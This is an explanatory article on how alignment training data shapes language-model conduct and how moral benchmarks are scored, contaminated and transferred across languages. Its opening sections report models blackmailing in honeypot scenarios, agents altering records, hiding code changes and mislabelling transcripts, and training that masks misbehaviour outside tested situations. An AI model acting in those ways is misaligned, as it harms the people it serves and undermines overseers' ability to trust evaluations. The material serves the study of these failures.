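Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the Claude 4 models' misconduct in honeypot evaluations to this kind of gap. When Anthropic trained those models, the vast majority of its alignment data was chats in which the model had no tools (functions that let it act outside the conversation). This had been enough for models that people used mainly for chatting, but in the blackmail scenario, where the model reads and sends emails, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

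The main alternative explanation was that Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded misconduct. The researchers tested this by running a reduced version of post-training on a smaller Claude model. Training that rewarded misconduct should have raised the misalignment rate, but the rate fell slightly and levelled off early. The researchers concluded that the behaviour came mostly from pretraining and that safety training had failed to remove it. The reduced version focused on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of the training, such as the coding tasks.

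The researchers also tested whether a small change to the chats would help. In the original reinforcement-learning environments, a user makes a harmful request or tries a jailbreak, and there is usually no system prompt (the instructions that set up the assistant's role). They left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where the harmful request might seem acceptable. The tools were useless for the request, and every conversation included a person.

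When the training mix included these modified chats, the model improved faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misconduct substantial in the introduction to their longer report, but in the results section they describe a "small but significant" gain in the rate of improvement. The evidence that the tools themselves helped is even weaker, because the system prompts changed at the same time and could account for some or all of the effect.

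Adding unused tools to the safety examples may help by removing a misleading cue. If every safety example is a plain chat and every prompt with tools is an ordinary work task, a model can learn to watch for harm only in plain chats. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Correct refusals that taught little

A more direct way to fill a gap is to write training scenarios like those in which the model misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them. In each, the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them with SFT. The average misconduct rate across three honeypot evaluations fell only from 22% to 15%.

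Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think this model was a poor judge of how an agent should behave in such situations.

They then added instructions to the system prompt Claude used when writing the answers, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still avoided the unethical option, but it wrote more about its values and the reasons for its choice. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

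Two published examples show the difference. In the example without the added instructions, an AI that diagnoses damage to fishing boats is competing with another system. It discusses speed and safety at length, then rules out sabotage in one sentence. In the example with the instructions, a security AI could falsify performance data. It explains that this would be deceptive, notes that the measure used to compare it with another system is inadequate, and decides to object through proper channels.

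The instructions also called for openness and respect for rules, so the assistant could learn from better conduct as well as fuller explanations. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but it shows that filtering for the right action is not enough, even when the scenarios closely resemble the test.

Training on scenarios close to the test can also hide misbehavior that remains in other situations. The near-test scenarios reduced misconduct in the honeypots but did not improve results on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

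Good results on the original blackmail and espionage scenarios have become hard to interpret. The original 2025 study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, reported that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran recent models on versions of the published scenarios and recorded no harmful actions, but it used only three runs per condition and concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. Anthropic's follow-up to the 2025 study found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript in other simulated deployments.

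### Advice to a person with a dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues got their best result from data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight. The assistant does not have to act, and its own goals are not at stake.

In one published example, a security architect for a power grid says that attackers move faster than the staff who must approve major defensive measures. He asks how much of the network automated systems should be allowed to affect without approval. The assistant declines to name a figure because people who know the grid should decide. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests limiting immediate automatic action to measures that are easy to reverse. The assistant is explaining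 why human approval matters, and an AI agent also needs to understand this when it could act without approval.

The table compares this dataset with the near-test scenarios. The rates are averages over the same three honeypot evaluations. The 1% for the full advice dataset follows from the reported effect of its final step.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
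| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, correct refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, with reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | not stated | 19% |

The small advice dataset matched the much larger set of near-test scenarios and did better on the broader assessment. This complicates the explanation based on missing tools, because the advice conversations contain no agent tasks either. Safety training apparently doesn't have to include every kind of situation if the model learns reasons that apply to new ones. In one published run of the blackmail scenario, a model trained on the advice considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted its shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

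Most of the benefit depended on the final step, in which a new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely below the rate with no extra training. When an earlier step that improved the users' questions was left out instead, misconduct rose only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

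The rewriting also makes the advice data harder to compare with the near-test data, because Kutasov and colleagues mention no such step for the near-test transcripts in their detailed account. With added instructions but no rewriting, near-test data reduced misconduct to 3% and advice data reduced it only to 19%, although the near-test set was about ten times larger. The advantage of the advice data may therefore come as much from careful editing as from the change of scenario. Token counts also leave out the extra work that went into each answer.

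### The same content as documents and as chat

Kutasov and colleagues also compared formats directly. They took documents about Claude's constitution and turned each one into a chat, in which a user asks about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant replies with the document's content. They then trained separate models on the documents and the chats.

The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up fewer facts about it. On open-ended questions, which test behaviour more than knowledge, they did only slightly better.

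The researchers tentatively suggest that a model learns many facts from documents in pretraining, while chat training mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. When an assistant's answers contain unfamiliar claims, the model may learn that the claims are true, or it may learn that the assistant tends to invent things when people ask about that topic.

The type of document mattered too. The best documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The researchers think such discussion helps because it explores the details instead of treating the constitution as a list of orders.

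The document collections were also far larger than the advice dataset, and one had over 300 million tokens. But the advice experiments started from a finished Claude model that already misbehaved less, so the results don't show which method is more efficient.

A model can learn good conduct from training data in chat format. Two versions of the advice dataset, both in chat form, led to misconduct rates of 1% and 19%, depending on how the assistant's answers were worded. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found a similar pattern in small models. Advice chats and stories based on Claude's constitution improved behaviour and resistance to jailbreaks, while chats and stories based on a value-free handbook about careful work weakened that resistance. Documents have a clearer advantage when the model has to learn facts, such as what its developer expects of it. A developer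 can use both chats and documents, since Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits add up.

Training on good documents and conversations may not protect a model from bad incentives later in training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that SDF does not prevent reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment.

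### Gestures, silence and delayed sanctions

Even a realistic conversation with good reasons leaves out part of how people teach each other norms. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Naomi has been driving for five hours on a road trip and wants her friend Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. In the scripted version, Naomi yawns and Lena notices. The separate agents could have used gestures too, but they explain everything aloud, and Naomi says she has been driving for five hours and is tired.

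Zhou and colleagues generally observed more non-verbal communication in scripts than in transcripts of separate agents. A writer who controls both characters can make one notice the other's yawn and interpret it correctly, but a real person might miss it or take it for boredom. Scripts may therefore teach a model that gestures have obvious meanings, while transcripts give it fewer gestures to learn from.

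Silence is even harder to record. If Maya asks Jonas to lie and he waits several seconds before saying "fine", she may infer from the pause that he disapproves. A transcript usually contains only the word. SOTOPIA's agents can choose to stay silent, but their silence takes up a turn and has no duration. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agent mode leaves out both the timing of turns and conversations with delayed replies.

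People may also show their disapproval long after a conversation ends. Suppose the manager believes the hospital story, but two weeks later a colleague who covered Maya's shift learns the truth and refuses to swap with her again. A transcript of the conversation with the manager would not include that refusal.

Gao and colleagues' simulations run for three days, so they can show some delayed effects. In one example, an agent called Isabella is supposed to host a coffee tasting. Before training, she invites nobody, another agent spreads the wrong details, and no one comes the next day. After training, the agents pass on the correct details and most of them attend. But this is a single example chosen to illustrate the results, and the researchers describe no punishment for the agent that spread the wrong details. The agents can tell from an empty café that the event failed, but not who was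 at fault.

Linked episodes like those in *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* could include such sanctions if the agents remembered who had misled them. An easier option would be to continue the transcript as a story that ends with the colleague refusing to swap shifts. Researchers could then train one model on the original transcript and another on the extended one, and compare the models' advice to Jonas.

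## Measuring whether the training worked

To compare two models' advice to Jonas, researchers need a way to score it. Most claims of success in this field rest on a few public datasets that researchers have turned into tests, usually multiple-choice. A model can score high because it favours good conduct, because it saw the test items in training, or because the right answers are worded more predictably than the wrong ones.

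### How the datasets become tests

Liu and colleagues tested Stable Alignment on six benchmarks. In four, each item has a prompt, an aligned text and at least one misaligned text, and the model gets a point if it favours the aligned one. In the other two, the model writes an answer and people rate it.

| Test | Prompt | What the test compares or rates |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful–harmless (HH) | One of 200 questions from Anthropic's preference dataset | The model's own answer, which people rate from 1 to 10 |
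| HH, adversarial | The same question, followed by a bad answer | The model's own answer, on the same scale |
| Moral Stories | The situation from a story | The moral and the immoral action |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | A question to a chatbot | An answer that fits a rule of thumb and one that seriously violates it |
| ETHICS, deontology part | A request | A response that respects a duty and one that doesn't |
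| TruthfulQA | A question that invites a common mistake | A true answer and false ones |

In the prompt for the story about the borrowed drill, for example, Priya breaks a bit while putting up shelves. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations, one in which she returns the drill with a new bit and an explanation, and one in which she hides the broken bit in its slot. According to Liu and colleagues, the prompt leaves out both the norm and Priya's intention.

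The bad answers in the test based on the Moral Integrity Corpus all have a severity of 4 or 5 on the five-point scale. A good score therefore shows that a model can tell acceptable answers from terrible ones, but not how it handles borderline cases.

Deontology is the branch of ethics concerned with duties. For example, a flatmate asked to feed the cat can reasonably refuse because of an allergy, but not because the cat is grey. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, so a higher score is weak evidence of how the model treats people.

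In the HH tests, people rated answers using nearly the same definition of alignment that the simulated neighbours in SANDBOX were given. Their ratings therefore measure how well the model learned that definition but don't test whether the definition is good. Each rating also combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, so it can't show whether a model improved by giving better help or by refusing more often.

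### Scoring by mutual information

A test can compare two answers by their log-probabilities. A log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, and a value closer to zero means a more likely answer. The trouble is that some phrases are likely after almost any question. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argues that raw probability is therefore a poor way to choose between answers, and proposes a correction based on pointwise mutual information:

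score = log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer alone)

Here is an illustrative case:

| | Log-probability given the question | Log-probability alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −12 | −14 | +2 |
| Answer B | −10 | −11 | +1 |

B has the higher raw probability, but it was already a common phrase. The question makes A about 7.4 times as likely as it is without the question, and B only about 2.7 times as likely, so A has the higher corrected score.

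The correction depends on how the answer's probability "alone" is measured. *Surface Form Competition* recommends measuring it after a short phrase typical of the task, because probabilities without any context are unreliable. Suppose such a phrase raises A's log-probability from −14 to −12.5 and leaves B's at −11. A's corrected score then falls to +0.5, and B again scores higher. Liu and colleagues report using mutual information but don't specify which version, so another team could get different scores from the same model.

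### What a score below chance means

Each Moral Stories item has one moral and one immoral action, so random guessing scores 0.50 on average. Liu and colleagues suggest in their description that items in the tests from the Moral Integrity Corpus and ETHICS also pair one good answer with one bad one, in which case guessing would score the same. They don't give a chance level for any of the tests.

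| Test | LLaMA | Alpaca | Alpaca with SFT | Stable Alignment | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ETHICS, deontology part | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

LLaMA and Alpaca score below 0.50 on all three tests. Chance could explain a small shortfall on one test, but it is an unlikely explanation for six low scores out of six. Random guessing would score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time on 1,000 items, and between 0.40 and 0.60 on 100 items. Liu and colleagues don't say how many stories they used.

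A model that reliably scores 0.40 can distinguish the two actions, because reversing all its choices would give 0.60. Something about the immoral actions must make them more likely to the model. They may often follow more directly from the situation. In one story, Todd is out with friends and wants to go to a bar when his parents phone. He ignores the call and goes in the immoral version, while in the moral version he first answers and promises to ring back. Subtracting each action's own probability would not remove an advantage that comes from fitting the situation.

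Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025), in *Histoires Morales*, provide the clearest evidence that such scores don't measure moral judgement. They translated Moral Stories into French and tested models in both languages. In English, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B assigned the moral action the higher probability in 46% of stories. When the researchers described the situation and asked the same model to choose, it picked the moral action in 94%. The 94% excludes stories that another model refused to answer, but these averaged 29 out of 12,000, too few to explain the difference.

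Leteno and colleagues compared uncorrected probabilities and included the norm and the intention in the prompt, so their test differs from Liu and colleagues'. Even so, their result makes it unlikely that Alpaca's 0.40 reflects immoral values. It also makes Stable Alignment's 0.78 harder to interpret. The training clearly changed which actions the model gave high probability, but even before training, the model might have picked most of the moral actions if asked to choose.

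The 0.78 and ChatGPT's 0.84 also probably measure different things. OpenAI's chat interface did not let outside researchers look up the probability of an answer they supplied, so the 0.84 probably comes from asking ChatGPT to choose an answer.

Likelihood scores can also change after very little training. Leteno and colleagues used DPO to train the base version of Mistral on pairs of actions from Moral Stories, then tested it on 3,500 other stories. Training on 84 pairs had a visible effect, and after 840 the model favoured the moral action almost every time. Training it to favour the immoral action worked just as well. A high score therefore means little if a model was trained on Moral Stories, though Stable Alignment was not.

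Chance levels also matter when comparing improvements. Calling a rise from 0.40 to 0.78 a near doubling is misleading because 0.40 is worse than guessing, which would score about 0.50. Measured from 0.50, Stable Alignment covers 56% of the distance to a perfect score, RRHF 48% and DPO 26%. TruthfulQA needs a separate baseline because its questions usually have several false answers, which puts chance well below 0.50. LLaMA's score of 0.28 there may be no worse than guessing.

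### Test items in the training data

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and finds that 66 used a fixed set of cases. Once such a set is public, as Moral Stories has been since 2020, later models may train on it, so a good score may partly reflect memory.

Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't fully solve this. For example, the HH test questions did not appear in Liu and colleagues' simulation, but they may resemble questions that did. Moral Stories, ProsocialDialog and SOTOPIA-π also all contain norms from Social Chemistry 101. A model trained on any of these four datasets may have learned a test's norms even if its training data didn't include the test's stories.

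Emelin and colleagues built one of their difficult test sets to address this. They converted every norm into a vector that represents its meaning and sorted the norms into 1,000 clusters. They measured the distance from each cluster to its nearest neighbour and reserved the most isolated clusters for testing. The average distance to the nearest cluster was 0.16 in the test set and 0.05 in the training set. Researchers evaluating a new training method could include the norms from its training data in the clustering and test only on norms far from any the model was trained on.

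### Wording cues

A model can also do well by noticing words that occur mostly in good actions or mostly in bad ones. To measure this, Emelin and colleagues listed the 100 words most strongly associated with one kind of action or the other. Stories in their training set contained 2.6 of these words on average, and stories in the test set contained none.

Even there, their classifier could judge 79% of actions correctly without knowing the norm or the situation. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, since some actions are wrong almost anywhere. But a score of 80% doesn't show that a model can apply a norm. The improvement when the model can read the norm is better evidence, and for this classifier it was nine points.

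An evaluator can run this check on any model by leaving out the norm. When Leteno and colleagues left it out, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 98% to 96% and Mistral's from 94% to 92%. These models may have known the norms already, or the wording may have revealed the answers. In either case, the test provides little evidence about whether they could follow a norm that was new to them.

### Rubrics and model judges

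Open-ended tests avoid some of these problems because the model has to produce its own reasoning, but that reasoning then has to be graded. MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) has 1,000 moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that the wording of the criteria had a large effect on the scores. MoReBench's instructions require each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar rewrote the 44% that were too specific, using GPT-5.4's suggestions and a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they graded the same answers again, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The table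 shows seven of these models.

| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped to rewrite the test, which could have favoured them. But they gained 19.6 and 17.3 points, close to the average gain of 18.4.

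In a second check, Zhu and Lazar had models write their own criteria for the dilemmas and matched 5,181 of these with human criteria that made the same or a similar point. The judge accepted 81.4% of answers under the human criteria and 89.4% of the same answers under the models' criteria. The human criteria often had extra requirements, such as that a solution be both "suitable and humane". Even among the most similar pairs, the gap was four percentage points.

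Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier results underestimated the models. The original criteria do seem too strict. But on the rewritten test, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores nearly the same as GPT-5.4. It is unclear from the scores alone whether small models are really that good at structured moral analysis or the criteria are now so general that almost any fluent answer meets them.

Another of their experiments has the same problem. Models wrote criteria for 100 dilemmas, and the judge checked how many of the philosophers' points they had included. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% and Llama 3.2 3B covered 81%, although their ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored 71 and 54. A long list is more likely to include any given point, so the task mostly tests what a model knows. Zhu and Lazar also note that nobody has given people the original task of answering the dilemmas. It is therefore unclear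 whether 60 would be a good score for a human.

A judge can also overrate the model under test, as GPT-4 did for the agents trained with SOTOPIA-π. Checking the judge's ratings against human ratings on a few hundred answers from an untrained model would miss this kind of error, so the check has to include answers from the trained model.

### Tests of moral competence

Many researchers now distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits the distinction to a paper by Julia Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Researchers disagree about whether the word "competence" suits language models at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language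 Models* (2026) argues that the models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

A practical way to test for a facsimile is to change a detail that shouldn't affect the model's judgement. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also cite research by Kilov and colleagues, who broke moral reasoning into steps, such as identifying the relevant features of a case and weighing them, and compared models with ethicists. Under favourable conditions, judges rated the models at least as highly as people, but irrelevant details could still sway the models.

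These results are compatible, because a model can reason well about a clearly written dilemma and still lose track of what matters when the text contains distractions. The second finding matters more for alignment training, since real requests are seldom clearly written dilemmas. If a trained model tells Jonas not to lie but changes its answer when he mentions that it is Maya's birthday, it has learned a typical answer rather than a norm.

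### Choosing the right option and acting on it

Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality much better than they behave, and that understanding doesn't predict behaviour. Most tests can't detect the difference between the two. All but one of the papers in their survey asked models for a verdict on a case, and only two let models act in an interactive setting. Three tested whether models notice they need more information.

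Nearly all the cases also pointed out what was morally relevant. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the remaining 1%. An agent doing real work has to notice for itself that something is wrong. Only one of the 69 papers made models find the moral issue in unfiltered information.

Asking a model for its reasons isn't enough to show that the training worked. About half of the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the stated reasons had produced those verdicts. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, a model continued to endorse its charter after mostly ceasing to follow it.

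*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) acknowledges that its survey asked isolated questions, whereas people usually talk to models over several turns. A model that answers Jonas correctly at first might give in after his third appeal to friendship.

To test behaviour directly, an evaluator could put a model in charge of Jonas's email and ask it to get Maya's shift excused. The inbox would hold dozens of messages about rotas and holidays, and one in which Maya mentions the concert she went to instead of working. The instructions would not mention honesty. The evaluator would then read what the model sent to the manager. A model could fail by inventing an illness, or by never opening the message about the concert and repeating a false excuse that Jonas had suggested.

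### Which older tests still separate models

Moral Stories can show little further improvement when a test asks models to choose directly between the moral and immoral actions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, already picks the moral action in 98% of the stories it answers. A new training method could gain at most two points, and some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous stories. The version that includes the consequences was never hard, because the happy endings reveal which action is moral.

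When Moral Stories is scored by likelihood, models' scores still vary widely, but the differences reflect wording and fine-tuning as much as judgement. MoReBench also separates recent models poorly. Twelve of the 13 models score between 87.5 and 91.8 with the rewritten criteria, and a nine-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5.4 with the original criteria.

In 2023, ChatGPT scored 0.79 on the Moral Integrity Corpus, 0.76 on ETHICS and 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which left room for improvement. But all three datasets have been public for years, so it is hard to tell whether a current model scores well because it memorized the answers. The datasets are still useful for comparing two copies of the same model that differ only in their final training, because both copies were pretrained on the same data.

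### A procedure for checking a claim

Someone who has to judge whether training on social-interaction data worked could ask for four things:

1. **A held-out set of norms.** The test should use newly written norms that are far in meaning from those in the training data. Each item should offer two actions of similar length, and the evaluator should vary their order. The results should include the chance level, the raw and corrected likelihood scores, the model's choices when asked outright, and its score without the norm. The number of items matters too. On 1,000 items, a difference between 80% and 84% is a little over two standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. On 200 items it is only about one.

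2. **A behavioural test.** The model should act as an agent in situations unlike its training scenarios, because training close to the test can hide misconduct that remains elsewhere. It also needs many runs. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time will get through 20 runs without a single failure more than a third of the time.

3. **Human raters.** They should not know which model wrote an answer, and they should rate harmlessness and helpfulness separately. Small differences need caution here as well. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two models' averages over 200 answers each has a standard error of about 0.15. The 0.13 points that Stable Alignment gained from self-critique on ordinary questions could then easily be noise.

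4. **A comparison with plain distillation.** A second copy of the model should train on the same teacher's direct answers to the same questions, with the same amount of text and the same training method. A third copy could train on answers that the teacher had criticised and revised alone. The benefit of the social interaction is the trained model's lead over these copies, which may be much smaller than its lead over the untrained model. Stable Alignment's lead over SFT on Moral Stories, 0.78 to 0.47, can't replace this comparison, because both models trained on answers from the simulated society.

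## Why norms learned in one culture fail in another

A model could pass all four of these checks and still give bad advice abroad, because people from a single country may have written both the training norms and the test. Researchers therefore also study cultural transfer, or how well norms learned from one group's data predict another group's judgements. Most of their evidence comes from tests of finished models, so it shows the failures more clearly than their causes.

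### Three ways to get it wrong

A model can apply a norm that doesn't fit the user's culture. Suppose a user in Lyon asks about carrying a pistol on late shifts, and the model discusses holsters and permits as it might with a user in Texas. Leteno and colleagues, who translated Moral Stories into French, give carrying weapons as an example of a strong difference between American and French norms.

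A model can also have the right norm and misapply it. In tests by Leteno and colleagues, Mistral 7B chose the moral action in 94% of the English stories but only 84% of the French ones. The prompt included the norm in both cases, so the model can't have lacked it.

A model's verdict can change with the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who stops exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. One model accepted this reason in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. Its Arabic explanation was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. This supports stopping, so the verdict looks like a reasoning mistake rather than an Arab norm about trainers.

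These failures need different remedies. Training on French stories might correct the advice about the pistol, but it would help less when a model fails to apply a norm it has just been given.

### Where the norms become narrower

Moral Stories used mostly American writers, and Social Chemistry 101 drew on English-language sources, which narrowed the range of norms from the start. More workers from the same pool would have added more rules but probably missed many of the same foreign customs.

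Simulation doesn't remove this limit. Liu and colleagues ran their simulated society in English and note that the data depended on the exact English prompts. Because simulated agents may mostly express mainstream judgements, they suggest that representing some groups may require models trained on text from those communities. Telling an agent to play a member of such a group might not be enough if the underlying model was trained on little of that group's writing.

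Researchers can lose minority views when they turn judgements into labels. One test that Farid and colleagues use, MoralExceptQA, records what share of people would accept breaking a rule in a given situation. They round that share to yes or no, so 51% approval and 99% approval produce the same label. For another test, they take the majority view of the three people who judged each dilemma. If 60% of a population would choose one of two actions, most of a random group of three will choose the other about 35% of the time, so the label can present a minority's choice as the community's norm.

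Pretraining text is also skewed towards English. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model trained mainly on English, for phrases that also appeared in its answers to moral questions. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer. But for Arabic answers, eight of the ten pages that matched most often were in English, and for Hindi answers, nine were. A matching phrase doesn't show that a page influenced the model's verdict, and only about 3% of the text in the English answers matched the training data word for word.

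### Moral Stories in French

The French version, *Histoires Morales*, provides some of the best evidence that norms can transfer. Leteno and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate all 12,000 stories, using a prompt that included mistakes found by French annotators and explanations of how to fix them. They also told the model to use French names and adapt the stories to French culture. In one story, John tips an employee a dollar, which the translation changes to Jean tipping a euro while keeping the custom of tipping.

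Four French annotators then judged 500 norms and the corresponding actions. A norm counted as suitable for France if at most one of them objected, and 98% met this standard. The annotators had more doubts about the actions labeled immoral. Most of them disagreed with the label for 4.2% of these actions, and they split evenly on another 7.2%.

The 98% figure probably overstates how much the two countries agree. The annotators were students, mostly in computer science. The original corpus also excludes controversial norms, which are probably the most likely to differ between countries. The check can find American norms that French people reject, but not French norms that no American worker thought of, because those can't appear in a translation.

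Leteno and colleagues attribute Mistral's ten-point gap mainly to a shortage of French in its training data, since the annotators accepted nearly all the norms. Some of the stories on which Mistral's answers differed between languages were also ambiguous. A separate classifier identified moral and immoral actions correctly in 83% of cases where Mistral was consistent across languages, but in only 73% where it wasn't.

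Llama-3.1-8B had almost no such gap, choosing the moral action in 98% of the English stories it answered and 97% of the French ones. But it refused to answer an average of 29 stories in English and 116 in French, even with the norm in the prompt. Both are small compared with 12,000, but accuracy alone doesn't show the difference.

### Judgements from six language groups

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, collected new judgements instead of translating old ones. Their dataset, UniMoral, covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 144 dilemmas modelled on those in psychological tests, and another 200 came from Reddit. The researchers machine-translated the dilemmas from English, checked the translations by hand, and recruited speakers of each language through an online research platform.

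Participants chose between two actions. For about half of the dilemmas, they also explained their choice and rated the principles behind it. They all filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

All six groups rated good character highly as a reason for acting. Arabic and Hindi speakers also put particular weight on people's rights, Spanish speakers on the good of the majority, and Russian speakers on duty. Chinese speakers gave politeness more weight than the other groups did.

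Kumar and Jurgens then tested whether information about a person helps a model predict that person's choice. They gave the person's moral values, cultural values, self-description or earlier choices to three models with up to eight billion parameters. Moral values helped most, but even with them the predictions were not significantly better than chance. They conclude that such information greatly improves performance, but this doesn't hold for predicting what people choose.

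Developers often describe a culture by its scores for traits such as individualism and expect the model to infer how its members would act. The result casts doubt on this approach. Larger models might do better, but the scores may contain too little information to predict behavior, since two people with the same profile can easily make different choices about a lost wallet.

### The same models in six languages

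Farid and colleagues, two of whom wrote the UniMoral paper, made a much larger comparison. In the first version, from 2025, they tested seven models in English, Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. In a revised version, they replaced German and Urdu with Arabic and Russian and tested 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026. They wrote the prompts in the language being tested and asked the models to reason before giving a verdict.

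The researchers used four sources of moral judgements. MoralExceptQA has 148 English scenarios about breaking rules. ETHICS, also in English, has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. CMoralEval has scenarios that people wrote and judged in Chinese, and the researchers used 6,072 of its items. They also took 194 dilemmas per language from UniMoral.

The table averages the 13 models' published scores. The measure, weighted F1, resembles accuracy but adjusts for how often each answer is correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5 when both answers are equally common.

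| Test | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| ETHICS, commonsense part | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CMoralEval | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| UniMoral | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models average highest in English on all four tests, including CMoralEval, which is from China. If the models had only Western norms, they should do badly on CMoralEval in every language, and if Chinese prompts elicited Chinese norms, they should do best on it in Chinese. The scores fit the first pattern better, but they are too close to chance to be good evidence of which norms the models have.

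Farid and colleagues argue that the gaps on UniMoral can't come from translation, because both the scenarios and the judgements are native to each language. Kumar and Jurgens say that only the judgements are native. Farid and colleagues also report that translated scenarios stay close in meaning to the originals, based on comparing the vectors a language model produces for them. But this comparison can miss changes in tone. In an early test for the French dataset, GPT-3.5 translated "get lost" with the ordinary French word for "leave", which keeps the literal meaning but loses the insult.

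The lowest scores probably have little to do with culture. On UniMoral's Hindi dilemmas, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 0.13, far below what guessing would score. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from 2024, scored 0.79 on the same dilemmas, slightly above its 0.77 in English. A model that only lacked knowledge of Hindi speakers' norms should do no worse than guessing, so the Gemma model may have had a more mechanical problem, such as a tendency to give the same number for every answer.

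Differences between models also show that the gap is avoidable. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 0.67 and 0.76 on UniMoral in all six languages. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did better in Arabic and Hindi, but Gemma 4's 26-billion-parameter model did worse in both languages than some smaller models in the same family.

The models' verdicts differed between English and Spanish on 18% of the scenarios from the English-language tests, and between English and Chinese on 21%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) also found an effect of language using a different method. They had 14 models play teachers and give open-ended answers to 88 dilemmas in English and Chinese, and the language influenced nine experts' ratings of how developed the moral reasoning was.

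### Five types of cross-language failure

Farid and colleagues sort the problems they found into five types, with initials that spell FAULT. They developed the types from 180 explanations.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework misfit | The model relies on an ethical theory that doesn't suit the setting | Explanations in Hindi relied more on duty, while those in the other five languages relied mostly on consequences |
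| Asymmetric judgement | The same scenario gets different verdicts | The model rejects the reason for leaving the trainer only in Arabic |
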